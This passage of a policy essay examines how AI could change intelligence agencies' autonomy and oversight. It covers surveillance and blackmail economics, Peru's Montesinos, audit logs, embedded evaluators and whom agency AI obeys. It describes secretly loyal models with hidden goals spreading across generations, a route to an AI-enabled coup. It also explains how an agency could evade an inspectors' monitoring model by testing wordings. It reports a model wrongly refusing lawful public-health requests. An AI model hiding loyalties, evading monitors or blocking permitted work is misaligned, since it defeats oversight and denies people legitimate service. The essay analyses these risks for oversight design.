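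3. Link it to other records of the same person. Older software usually needed a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number. Language models can also go by what people write and how they write it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles.
4. Build a profile. Models can infer political views from text that never states them. An analyst can also work in the other direction and ask which people in a dataset hold a certain view.
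5. Pick out whatever would damage the person. This is much the same kind of search, so AI can presumably do it too.
6. Use it. Someone has to decide what to demand, and the politician has to believe the threat.

AI can therefore do most of the work in the first five steps, but it makes mistakes. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. This is a serious problem when an agency searches for terrorists among millions of people, because nobody can check every name. It matters less for blackmail, because the agency needs only a few good finds and can have a trusted officer check them.

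### The cost of listening to four million phones

Pakistan's interception system can reportedly cover more than four million phones at once. If each carried ten minutes of speech a day, listening to all of it would take about 667,000 hours, or about 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

At 150 words a minute, ten minutes of speech is 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four million phones would then produce 8 billion tokens a day. The prices in this comparison are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

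| | Human listeners | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $10 per shift | $0.10 per hour transcribed, $1 per million tokens read |
| Cost per day | $833,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost per year | $304 million | $27 million |

Transcription accounts for nearly 90 percent of the AI cost, so text messages would be much cheaper to process than calls. Even if the model cost ten times as much per token, the AI would cost less than a fifth as much as the listeners. At $100 a shift, which is closer to wages in a rich country, the listeners would cost $8.3 million a day, more than 100 times as much as the AI.

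The estimate leaves out the cost of intercepting and storing the calls, and of running the model on secure computers. It also excludes the model's written summaries and any comparison of today's calls with last year's. Some languages need more tokens than English, and bad phone lines and slang cause errors, which the estimate doesn't account for either.

People also have to check the results. If the AI wrongly flagged one phone in a thousand each day, staff would have to check 4,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that is work for about 83 people. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, the agency would need about 830. The agency would still need human listeners, but perhaps one for every hundred or thousand it would have needed without AI.

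Legislators, however, are so few that a shortage of labour has never protected them from an agency determined to listen. On the same assumptions, the 535 members of the US Congress would produce only about 89 hours of speech a day, which 11 people could cover.

The need for human listeners did more to protect the people around politicians than the politicians themselves. If each member has 200 relatives, aides, donors and friends, the agency would have to monitor 107,000 phones, which would take about 2,200 listeners. At the assumed prices, AI could do it for about $2,000 a day. AI would also make old recordings more useful. When a little-known politician becomes chair of an oversight committee, an agency could search years of stored calls that nobody had a reason to listen to at the time.

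### What agencies say they use AI for

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that nobody helped write it, and that Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Government Executive (2026), these co-workers would help draft key judgments, edit reports and check them against the agency's professional standards, with people still involved.

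The CIA is also trying to standardise and integrate data across the agency. Its director, John Ratcliffe, announced a "data sprint" to do this in a June speech, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), but gave no details of what analysts would then do with the data.

British agencies have disclosed less. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British agencies probably also use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. The campaign group inferred much of this from procurement notices, leaks and the practices of other countries.

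American agencies also buy data about Americans from commercial brokers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records, and in June 2026 it extended this to shorter periods. But agencies take the position that the rule does not cover data they buy. Just Security collects press reports of what the military has bought:

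- The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included users in the United States.
- Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.
- Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Spokesman-Review, it had earlier wanted to use AI from another company, Anthropic, to analyze bulk commercial data about Americans, but Anthropic refused. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon now does this analysis with another company's model.

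The Pentagon has not revealed how much data it buys, and any FISA court ruling on AI in Section 702 surveillance remains classified. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make law enforcement agencies disclose their purchases too. None of these accounts describes an agency using AI to search for compromising material on elected politicians. The case for worrying about that depends on what AI can do and what agencies did before they had it.

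### Montesinos and the price of Peru's checks and balances

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's national intelligence service, the SIN, in the 1990s. He had been an army officer and then a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers before President Alberto Fujimori, a political newcomer elected in 1990, made him an adviser. Montesinos bribed politicians, judges and the owners of television channels, asked for receipts, and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori elected for a third term.

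| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the biggest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

(The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records are incomplete.)

Montesinos needed to bribe only enough members of Congress to secure a majority. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants. He could ignore the other 52, and no single member could demand much because he could bribe someone else instead. The Supreme Court decided cases by majority, so he needed only three of its five judges.

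Television was different because one honest channel could tell the whole country what the others were hiding. Montesinos therefore had to buy every channel with a large audience, and each owner could hold out for more. McMillan and Zoido add that viewers of a broadcast know that everyone else has seen it too, which makes it easier to protest together. They conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. Owners were also richer than judges, so a small bribe would not have tempted them. But McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole difference in bribes, since the channels were heavily in debt.

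When an owner refused to cooperate, both sides suffered badly. Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. After the channel investigated Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, and with it his right to own a television station. The decision led to protests in Lima and criticism from the US House of Representatives.

Montesinos also used blackmail. SIN agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used the films against military officers. But the recordings of bribes were probably more important. A politician who had taken his money on camera could not denounce him without incriminating himself. The tapes would also have ruined President Fujimori, so he could not fire Montesinos. In the first section's model, this brought s, the sanction Montesinos could expect from his superior, close to zero.

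This makes Peru a case of both political misuse and agency autonomy. Montesinos used the SIN to keep Fujimori in office, as Fujimori wanted, which also made Montesinos almost impossible to dismiss. Fujimori later said nobody had imagined Montesinos was working for himself, but McMillan and Zoido find it implausible that Fujimori did not know what Montesinos was doing.

AI would have helped with some of this. Montesinos tapped the phones of enemies and allies to find people he could buy and to check that they kept their side of the deal. In an earlier draft of the study, he tells a television owner that his staff transcribe broadcasts 24 hours a day so that he can measure how much airtime each side gets. AI can now do that easily. But it could not have replaced the cash, or the power over promotions that let him put old classmates in 13 of the military's top 17 posts.

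Montesinos fell from power after his bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape of him paying the congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Two opposition politicians obtained the tape, and one showed it at a press conference on September 14, 2000. Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, played it repeatedly until the bigger channels joined in. Fujimori soon fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

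An intelligence chief in Montesinos's position therefore has to neutralise a majority of the legislature and the top court, the senior officers, every outlet with a mass audience, and his own staff. AI would help most with the staff, since software can keep the accounts without a bookkeeper. The media are probably harder to control now than in 2000, because anyone with the tape could put it online.

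### Whether a politician would believe the threat

A damaging secret gives an agency leverage only if the politician thinks the agency might reveal it. As a rough condition, a politician gives in when

r × d > c

where r is the chance that the agency publishes the secret if the politician refuses, d is the damage this would do, and c is the cost of giving in. If d is 50 and c is 10 (again, illustrative numbers), r has to be above 0.2.

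AI mainly affects d, because better searches find worse secrets, and about more people. It affects r much less. If an agency publishes a senator's private calls, people will ask how it got them, and it may have broken the law to do so. The FBI tried to avoid such questions about its recordings of Martin Luther King by offering them to reporters, but the Justice Department learned of several of the offers.

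Purchased data could make leaks safer for the agency. If a broker sells the location history of a politician's phone, the agency can leak it without revealing a wiretap, and a newspaper could plausibly have bought the same records.

Exposure doesn't always bring down a regime. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, used files on businesspeople, judges and politicians to threaten them with prosecution. In 2000 an opposition politician released recordings, secretly made by one of Kuchma's bodyguards, in which Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but he stayed in power. McMillan and Zoido think exposure worked in Peru partly because the economy was weak and Fujimori had just won a blatantly rigged election.

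The condition also depends on what the politician believes the agency has, rather than on what it actually has. As with Hoover's files, the agency would not have to threaten anyone. A legislator who knows that the agency can search years of calls and location records in an afternoon may assume it would find something damaging and vote as it wants, even if it never runs the search.

### Fake recordings

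McMillan and Zoido call the Peruvian videotapes "indisputable proof" and contrast them with newspaper allegations, which Montesinos could cast doubt on by denying them. AI can now generate realistic video and imitate a voice, so a politician caught on tape can more plausibly claim that the tape is fake. This makes exposure less damaging and so weakens blackmail.

Convincing AI fakes also protect the agency. If they had existed at the time, Montesinos could have called the Kouri tape a fabrication, and the bigger channels would have had an excuse not to show it. Kouri instead claimed that the money was a personal loan from the head of the secret police, a defence so implausible that it may have helped to spread the story.

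It is harder to dismiss a recording as fake when other evidence supports it, such as bank transfers, phone locations or a witness. An agency that has linked many kinds of records can supply such evidence more easily than a lone whistleblower can. Fakes may therefore do more to discredit leaks about agencies than leaks by them, but this is a guess, and a whistleblower with access to the agency's files could also bring supporting documents.

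### Rules on what AI may search

The law can restrict what an agency does with its data even if the technology is cheap. In foreign intelligence surveillance, the main American rules set a limit of about five years on keeping unreviewed material about Americans, hide their names in reports, and restrict searches for them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) argues that language models weaken all three:

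- Officials can keep material longer if it has foreign intelligence value. A model could write such justifications in huge numbers, and the official who has to sign them could hardly read them all.
- A report may call someone "USP1" instead of using a name. A model that reads several reports together could work out who this is, without anyone filing the usual request.
- The search rules apply when an analyst enters an American's name, email address or other identifier. A model asked who is organising a protest could produce the name without anyone having entered it.

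The third problem seems the most serious for politicians. An analyst could ask which legislators' aides have money troubles and get a list of names without searching for any of them. However, these are arguments about what models could do, not documented violations. The article also comes from a supporter of stricter surveillance laws.

Lawmakers could close this gap by treating any answer that singles out an American as a search for that person, whatever the analyst typed. The FISA court reportedly reasoned similarly about the agencies' filters in March 2026. But the court's approval covers only programmes such as Section 702. Under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the NSA's collection abroad, agencies can gather communications in bulk without naming a target. The NSA once recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises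 this collection, and the executive branch writes the rules for searching it.

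## What overseers can learn about an agency that relies on AI

When no court supervises a search, as with the NSA's collection under Executive Order 12333, legislators mostly have to ask the agency about it. Officials have sometimes given false or incomplete answers. If AI did much of the work, even honest officials might be unable to explain it fully.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is AI whose workings are hard to understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025).

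Deeks argues in a book, and more briefly in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, that an overseer who gets past an agency's secrecy may find that the officials in charge don't fully understand the decisions they make with AI. Classification hides an agency's decisions from the public and most of the government. Congress sees some of them but has few staff and limited expertise, and the courts largely defer to the executive. Agencies are now using AI in this hidden work, for example to pick out threatening activity in thousands of hours of drone footage. Users, and often the programmers too, can't tell why such a system made a particular recommendation.

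Deeks thinks this makes it harder to judge whether an agency acted lawfully and effectively, who was responsible, and whether it can justify what it did:

| Question | What classification hides | What an opaque model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful? | The operation itself | Doubt about whether the AI tool complies with the law |
| Was it effective? | The evidence behind the policy | Doubt about how good the model's predictions were |
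| Who was responsible? | Who took the decision | Doubt about who should answer for a model's error |
| Can the agency justify it? | Reasons that officials won't give in public | Reasons that officials may not have even in private |

Patel's (2025) Lawfare review of Deeks's book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, gives two examples of how AI could make oversight harder. Government lawyers assessing legality may struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not realise there is anything to investigate.

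In the first section's model, most of this lowers p, the chance that superiors detect disobedience. The problem of responsibility also lowers s, the expected sanction, because an official can blame the AI system, and dismissing the system would not deter it. But Deeks does not assume bad faith, and she worries just as much that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink.

Overseers can't look inside a human analyst's head either, but they manage by asking for sources and questioning people under oath. Asking for sources works for AI as well. If a model drafts a report that cites 12 intercepted messages, anyone with clearance can read the messages and decide whether they support it. Not being able to see how a model reasons is a bigger problem when it combines thousands of weak signals into a score, such as the chance that someone is a foreign agent, because there may be no short list of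 reasons to check. Overseers can still measure how often the model is right by testing it on old cases where they know the answer, but those tests can't confirm that a particular score is right.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's criticisms

Deeks's main proposal is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one that makes presidents approve covert operations and report them to Congress. It would require reports on how agencies use AI, make agencies notify Congress of certain decisions, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff.

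Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, thinks reporting would be an improvement but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a single event that a president can approve and Congress can ask about. An AI system that supports commanders on a battlefield may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs deserve a report. Patel also asks what legislators should receive, such as training data, an inventory or simulations, and whether their staff could evaluate it.

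Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI. Patel expects agencies to resist and warns that their explanations could be boilerplate. She prefers specific duties, such as a declassification review of important FISA court opinions on AI. That has worked before, since much of what the public knows about Section 702 comes from declassified opinions. But the government missed its deadline for releasing the court's March 2026 opinion, so these duties also depend on someone enforcing them.

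They disagree most about technology companies. Deeks hopes that companies, foreign allies and state governments can restrain agencies that need their help. Patel doubts that companies will do so while they are urging the government to adopt AI and warning it against regulation. Events since her review partly support both views. Anthropic refused to analyse bulk data about Americans for the Pentagon, which is the kind of check Deeks hopes for, but its refusal did not keep other companies' AI off the Pentagon's classified networks.

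Patel is more hopeful about overseers inside the agencies, if Congress guarantees them staff and lets them report directly to its committees. An agency's chief AI officer is supposed to both promote AI and make sure it respects people's rights. Patel also likes Deeks's idea of an expert board similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, though it would need far more resources than the existing board, which is down to a single member.

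### When the agency has the better AI

An overseer could also fall behind because the agency has better AI. Forethought uses the term "exclusive access" mainly to describe the risk of a coup if a few officials or executives keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. It notes that such systems could do a month or more of thinking in a day. An agency might need a much smaller lead than that to defeat a congressional inquiry.

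Suppose a committee with ten investigators calls an agency's leaders to testify. The agency's AI could read everything the members have said about intelligence, predict their questions and check the witnesses' planned answers against each other. Afterwards it could search the committee's draft report for weak points. A good legal department already does some of this, but it takes weeks and can't pursue every point.

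AI could also make legal justifications easier to produce. An agency that wants to start a doubtful programme needs a legal argument for it, and its lawyers can write only a limited number. A model could draft 50 and show the director the one that is hardest to fault. That argument might be sound, but overseers would no longer learn much from the agency's ability to produce one.

An agency's most lasting advantage may come from giving advice. It can mislead a president by emphasis alone, as the FBI did in its reports to Johnson on the antiwar movement. If the agency's AI is the only system that has processed all the intelligence, the president has no easy way to learn what the advice leaves out.

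Leaders who depend on this advice may also become reluctant to punish the agency, just as presidents who valued Hoover's reports had a reason to keep him. This lowers s even if the advice is honest. Patel raises a further problem, that people tend to defer to automated results.

Much of the agency's lead would disappear if Congress and the president's staff had equally good models. But the agency would still have the raw intelligence, and a model that can read only finished reports can't find what they leave out. So equal access has to include the data as well as the models.

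### One decision, from intercept to briefing

A made-up case shows where overseers could step in. Suppose an agency suspects a foreign government of shipping missiles to a militia and wants the president's permission to sabotage the ship.

| Stage | What happens | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The agency intercepts 2 million messages in a week | Whether it had legal authority to target these people |
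| Selection | AI picks out 300 messages as relevant | The messages it rejected |
| Translation | AI translates and summarises the 300 | The summaries against the originals |
| Assessment | AI drafts a judgment that a shipment is likely, citing 12 messages | Whether a different model reaches the same judgment |
| Review | An analyst approves the draft | How long the analyst took and what changed |
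| Briefing | The president reads one page, with sabotage as an option | Whether any doubts dropped out along the way |

Selection is the hardest stage to check. Suppose that 50 of the rejected messages suggest the sale has fallen through. An inspector who read a random 1,000 of the rejected messages would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of the 50. A better check would be to have a second model search all 2 million for evidence that no shipment is coming.

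The review stage could become a formality. An analyst who receives 40 drafts a day can't read 12 intercepts for each, and a log might show an approval after 30 seconds. Under the law on covert operations, the president would have to approve the sabotage in writing and report it to Congress, but Congress would then have a record only of the decision, not of the 50 missing messages.

Overseers can make some checks only after the agency has acted. If the agency sabotages the ship and it turns out to be carrying tractors, overseers learn something about that one judgment. They would learn more by scoring several hundred of the agency's predictions against what happened.

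### The cryptography episode

In late 2026 the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones, became involved in a dispute over who should have a particular AI capability. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet, and both told the US government.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), two unnamed sources said that Google had paused too and that the NSA was considering two rules. One would give the agency a first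 look at any significant codebreaking discovery, and the other would require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were consulting the government on what to disclose and when, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to fix it.

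On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same flaw. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

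OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed on a podcast, saying that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A pause might help if it gave people time to replace weak encryption. But Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to do this in their own systems, and one of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause would probably hold back American research for too long and still end before American systems were secure.

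The first look is the important part for civilian control because it would give the NSA exclusive access in one narrow field. The agency would learn of a flaw before anyone who might question its decision to keep the flaw secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills to test the top models for such dangers. If so, the president and Congress would have to rely largely on the NSA's own advice when deciding how much control to give it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but approves of it.

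The NSA seems to have been carrying out the Trump administration's policy, and perhaps helping to shape it, and none of this is evidence that it disobeyed elected leaders. According to VandeHei, the administration asked for the pause. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the companies' statement along with one in which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised their cooperation with the government.

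The companies also had the capability before the agency tried to restrict it. If that pattern holds, a security agency won't get exclusive access to a capability just by waiting for AI to improve. It would have to persuade or force others to give up theirs. That is hard to do secretly, and in this case the newspapers found out within weeks.

### Records that overseers could read in full

AI could also make an agency much easier to inspect than Hoover's FBI was. Hoover's staff could make decisions by telephone, describe a microphone as an informant or destroy the memorandum that approved a break-in. Software can record an AI agent's instructions, every file it opens and every draft it writes. Overseers could also rerun a decision with one fact changed. If a model recommends investigating a candidate, they could switch the candidate's party and see whether the model still recommends investigating.

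Records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. The FBI had roughly 500,000 case files, too many for the Church Committee to search for late COINTELPRO actions. If each file had 100 pages of 500 tokens, the collection would total 25 billion tokens. At the previous section's assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read it all for $25,000, plus the cost of scanning.

Reading every action helps most when abuses are rare. Suppose an agency's AI takes 100,000 actions a year, of which 20 are improper. Inspectors can read 500 of the actions and recognise any improper ones among them. Alternatively, they can have a model read all 100,000 and then read everything it flags. The model catches 80 percent of the improper actions but also flags 1 percent of the proper ones.

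| | Sample of 500 | Model reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Improper actions found, on average | 0.1 | 16 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 0.10 | Over 0.99 |
| Actions for staff to read | 500 | About 1,016 |

In the first section's example, the agency disobeyed when its chance of detection was below 0.2. Using the model would deter it but take about twice as much staff time as sampling, which would not deter it.

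The "over 0.99" assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. If the agency knows which model the inspectors use, it can try different wordings on its own copy until it finds one that the model lets through, and use that wording for all 20. An agency with better AI than its inspectors would be especially good at this. Inspectors could reduce the risk by using models from several developers and still reading a random sample themselves.

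They would also need to know that the agency hasn't altered the records. One way is to give each entry in the log a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. The agency sends the newest fingerprint to the overseer every day. If anyone edits an old entry, all the fingerprints after it change and no longer match the overseer's copies.

But even a perfect log shows only what was entered in it, and the FBI's count of its searches didn't include the filtered ones. An officer could also use a computer that isn't connected to the log, or give an order in person. To catch hidden AI work, inspectors could compare the computing power an agency has used with the amount its log accounts for. They can do little about orders given in person, except question the people who were there.

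To do this, overseers need the legal power to compel documents and testimony, and staff with security clearances, who must also judge the thousand or so flagged cases. Overseers should hold the records themselves. Otherwise the agency might search their files, as the CIA searched those of Senate staff.

Giving overseers a second copy of an agency's most sensitive records would create another target for foreign spies, and the copy would contain a great deal about private citizens. Politicians who could search it might look up their opponents, so a tool meant to limit agency autonomy could make political misuse easier. Detecting more misconduct also would not make anyone more willing to punish it.

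### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have begun experimenting with something like this kind of inspection. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, METR sees the material and publishes its conclusions. An intelligence committee tries to solve a similar problem by reading secret documents on the public's behalf.

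Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The case for letting evaluators inside is that a finished product reveals too little about how a company made it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a model's release can miss dangers that arise while the company is still developing it or using it internally. They also reveal little about whether the company's monitoring works. An inspector who sees only an agency's finished reports is in a similar position. (Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument.)

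*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written a month before the announcement, argues that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

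A company can also deliver less than it voluntarily promised. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access as well. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even full access may not achieve much if the evaluators' findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

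An inspector general at a security agency has a stronger right to see documents than METR does, because it comes from a statute and doesn't depend on the agency's goodwill. METR is better able to inform the public, since an inspector general's most important findings are often classified. METR also doesn't work for a president who might dismiss it, as Trump dismissed many of the inspectors general in 2025.

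## Whether AI would obey the agency, the elected leader or the law

Inspectors can find disobedience only after it has happened, but there might be much less of it if an agency's AI always did what the president ordered. Nixon's agency heads told him in writing that the mail opening had stopped when it hadn't. A president with perfectly obedient AI could get a list of every programme that opens mail by ordering the AI to produce one.

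AGI might give a president such direct control over security agencies that their autonomy disappeared, and political misuse would then be the larger danger. This is a serious argument against the idea that AGI would make the agencies harder to control. Hoover's objections sank the Huston Plan in 1970, but an AI that obeyed the president would not have objected.

Misuse by a president may also be harder to punish than misuse by an agency director, at least in the United States. A president can dismiss a director quickly, whereas removing a president by impeachment takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The expected sanction, s in the first section's model, is therefore usually lower for a president who breaks the law than for a director who does. AI that obeyed the president would shift freedom of action from directors to presidents. Elections offer some protection, since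 voters can replace a president after four years, whereas Hoover remained a director for 48. But a president can use an agency against an election rival, as Johnson did on a small scale in 1964.

The objection depends on the president controlling the AI. An agency normally sets up its own software and decides who can change the settings, so unless somebody arranges otherwise, its AI will take instructions from the director's staff rather than the White House. Even an obedient AI would also have to interpret vague orders. If Roosevelt had told an AI to investigate "subversive activities", it would have needed a definition, and whoever configured it could have supplied one.

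### Four possible masters

| The AI obeys | Who gains freedom | Main check that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agency head | The head, over both staff and president | The president can dismiss the head |
| The elected leader | The leader, over the agency | Legislators, courts and voters |
| The law | Whoever interprets the law | Higher courts and new legislation |
| Its developer | The company, over the agency and the president | The agency can change supplier |

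An AI that obeys the agency head could obey either the office or the person who holds it. If it obeys the office, a president who fires the director also hands the AI, and everything it has recorded, to the successor. Under that arrangement, J. Edgar Hoover's secretary could not have spent weeks destroying his files after his death. If it obeys the person, a dismissed director might keep control of the AI until engineers could lock him out, which would greatly weaken the president's main check on the agency, the power to fire its director.

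AI that obeys the president would make the agency more answerable to the president but not to Congress, whose members are also elected. The AI would help mislead them if the president told it to. A president can't issue thousands of instructions a day, so aides would give most of them in the president's name. The AI might carry out an aide's private project as faithfully as a presidential decision.

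If the AI puts the law first, the agency head and the president both lose some freedom, and government lawyers and judges gain influence. If it puts its developer first, a company that nobody elected could limit what every agency using its model can do. Those limits could prevent abuses, but they could also stop an elected government from carrying out a lawful policy.

Real AI systems will probably answer to the developer, the agency, the president and the law, each to some extent. The developer trains the model, the agency adds instructions, and both are subject to the law and to the president's orders. The important design choice is which of these takes priority when they conflict.

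### Singular and secret loyalties

Forethought describes two ways the choice of whom AI obeys could go badly wrong. With singular loyalty, developers openly build AI to obey one person or office, with no higher duty to the law. With secret loyalty, the AI appears to serve an institution but is really built to serve someone else.

Forethought doesn't expect singular loyalty to be the default. It thinks there will be pressure to make government and military AI follow the law, because these systems will attract a lot of scrutiny. But leaders have reasons to want loyal AI even if they aren't planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples of how they might get it, a popular president demands that AI across the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president go ahead.

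In another example, robots replace soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey an illegal order. This example seems more worrying for security agencies because it doesn't require anyone to intend a coup. An agency in a hurry could make the same mistake by training an AI analyst to follow both surveillance law and the director without specifying which comes first.

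Secret loyalty could spread through several generations of AI:

1. The chief executive of an AI company replaces engineers with AI that obeys the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders it to make the next models secretly loyal.
3. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors.
4. A government or army puts one of the successors to work.

Inside a security agency, a model with hidden goals would resemble a foreign mole but could do much more damage, because copies of it might be working at every desk, while a human mole sees only what one job allows. Researchers have built such models as demonstrations, and nobody can yet reliably show that a given model has no hidden goals.

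Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Intelligence chiefs fit this list only partly, unless they are also senior military officers, as at the ISI. An intelligence chief could plausibly demand exclusive access to a powerful model on security grounds. The chief's staff might also help test government AI for hidden loyalties, which would put them in a good position to conceal one.

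But intelligence chiefs seldom command troops, and they don't usually train frontier models. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but most intelligence chiefs don't have even that many. They could more realistically aim to become almost impossible to dismiss, as Vladimiro Montesinos did in Peru, and AI loyal to a single agency's chief could help with that. Forethought's argument therefore applies more directly to presidents and generals than to an agency that mainly wants to be left alone.

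### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI loyal to the agency or to the elected leader would be less dangerous if it refused unlawful orders, whoever gave them. Proponents call this law-following AI. It would restore some of the check that an agency loses when it replaces staff who might refuse such orders, and perhaps provide a stronger one, since most staff in the historical cases went along.

Forethought recommends that developers' model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, require models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Models that do AI research should also refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. But the company said that the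 constitution covers the models it offers to the general public, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

**Secret law.** Much surveillance law is in classified court opinions and legal memoranda, and a model can't apply rules it hasn't seen. Even with full access, it would have to decide whose interpretation to follow. The FBI's second search filter, for example, apparently had the Justice Department's approval until the FISA court reportedly objected. A model that deferred to the department would have run the filter, while one that relied on its own reading of the statute might have refused and been right. But few people would want a model to overrule government lawyers whenever it disagreed with them. As a compromise, the model could follow the department's opinion but automatically notify the court when no judge has reviewed that opinion.

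Anyone who can retrain a model can probably remove its refusals. A director can dismiss or transfer staff who object, but they may tell others what happened. Retraining a model is less likely to attract attention. Congress could require an inspector general or a court to approve each new version, but the reviewer would need the skills to test it, and new versions arrive every few months.

**Mistaken refusals.** In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Similar errors in a security agency could delay urgent work. A model that judged orders as accurately as the inspectors' model in the previous section's example would block about 1,000 lawful actions a year to stop 16 improper ones, and staff would soon demand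 an override.

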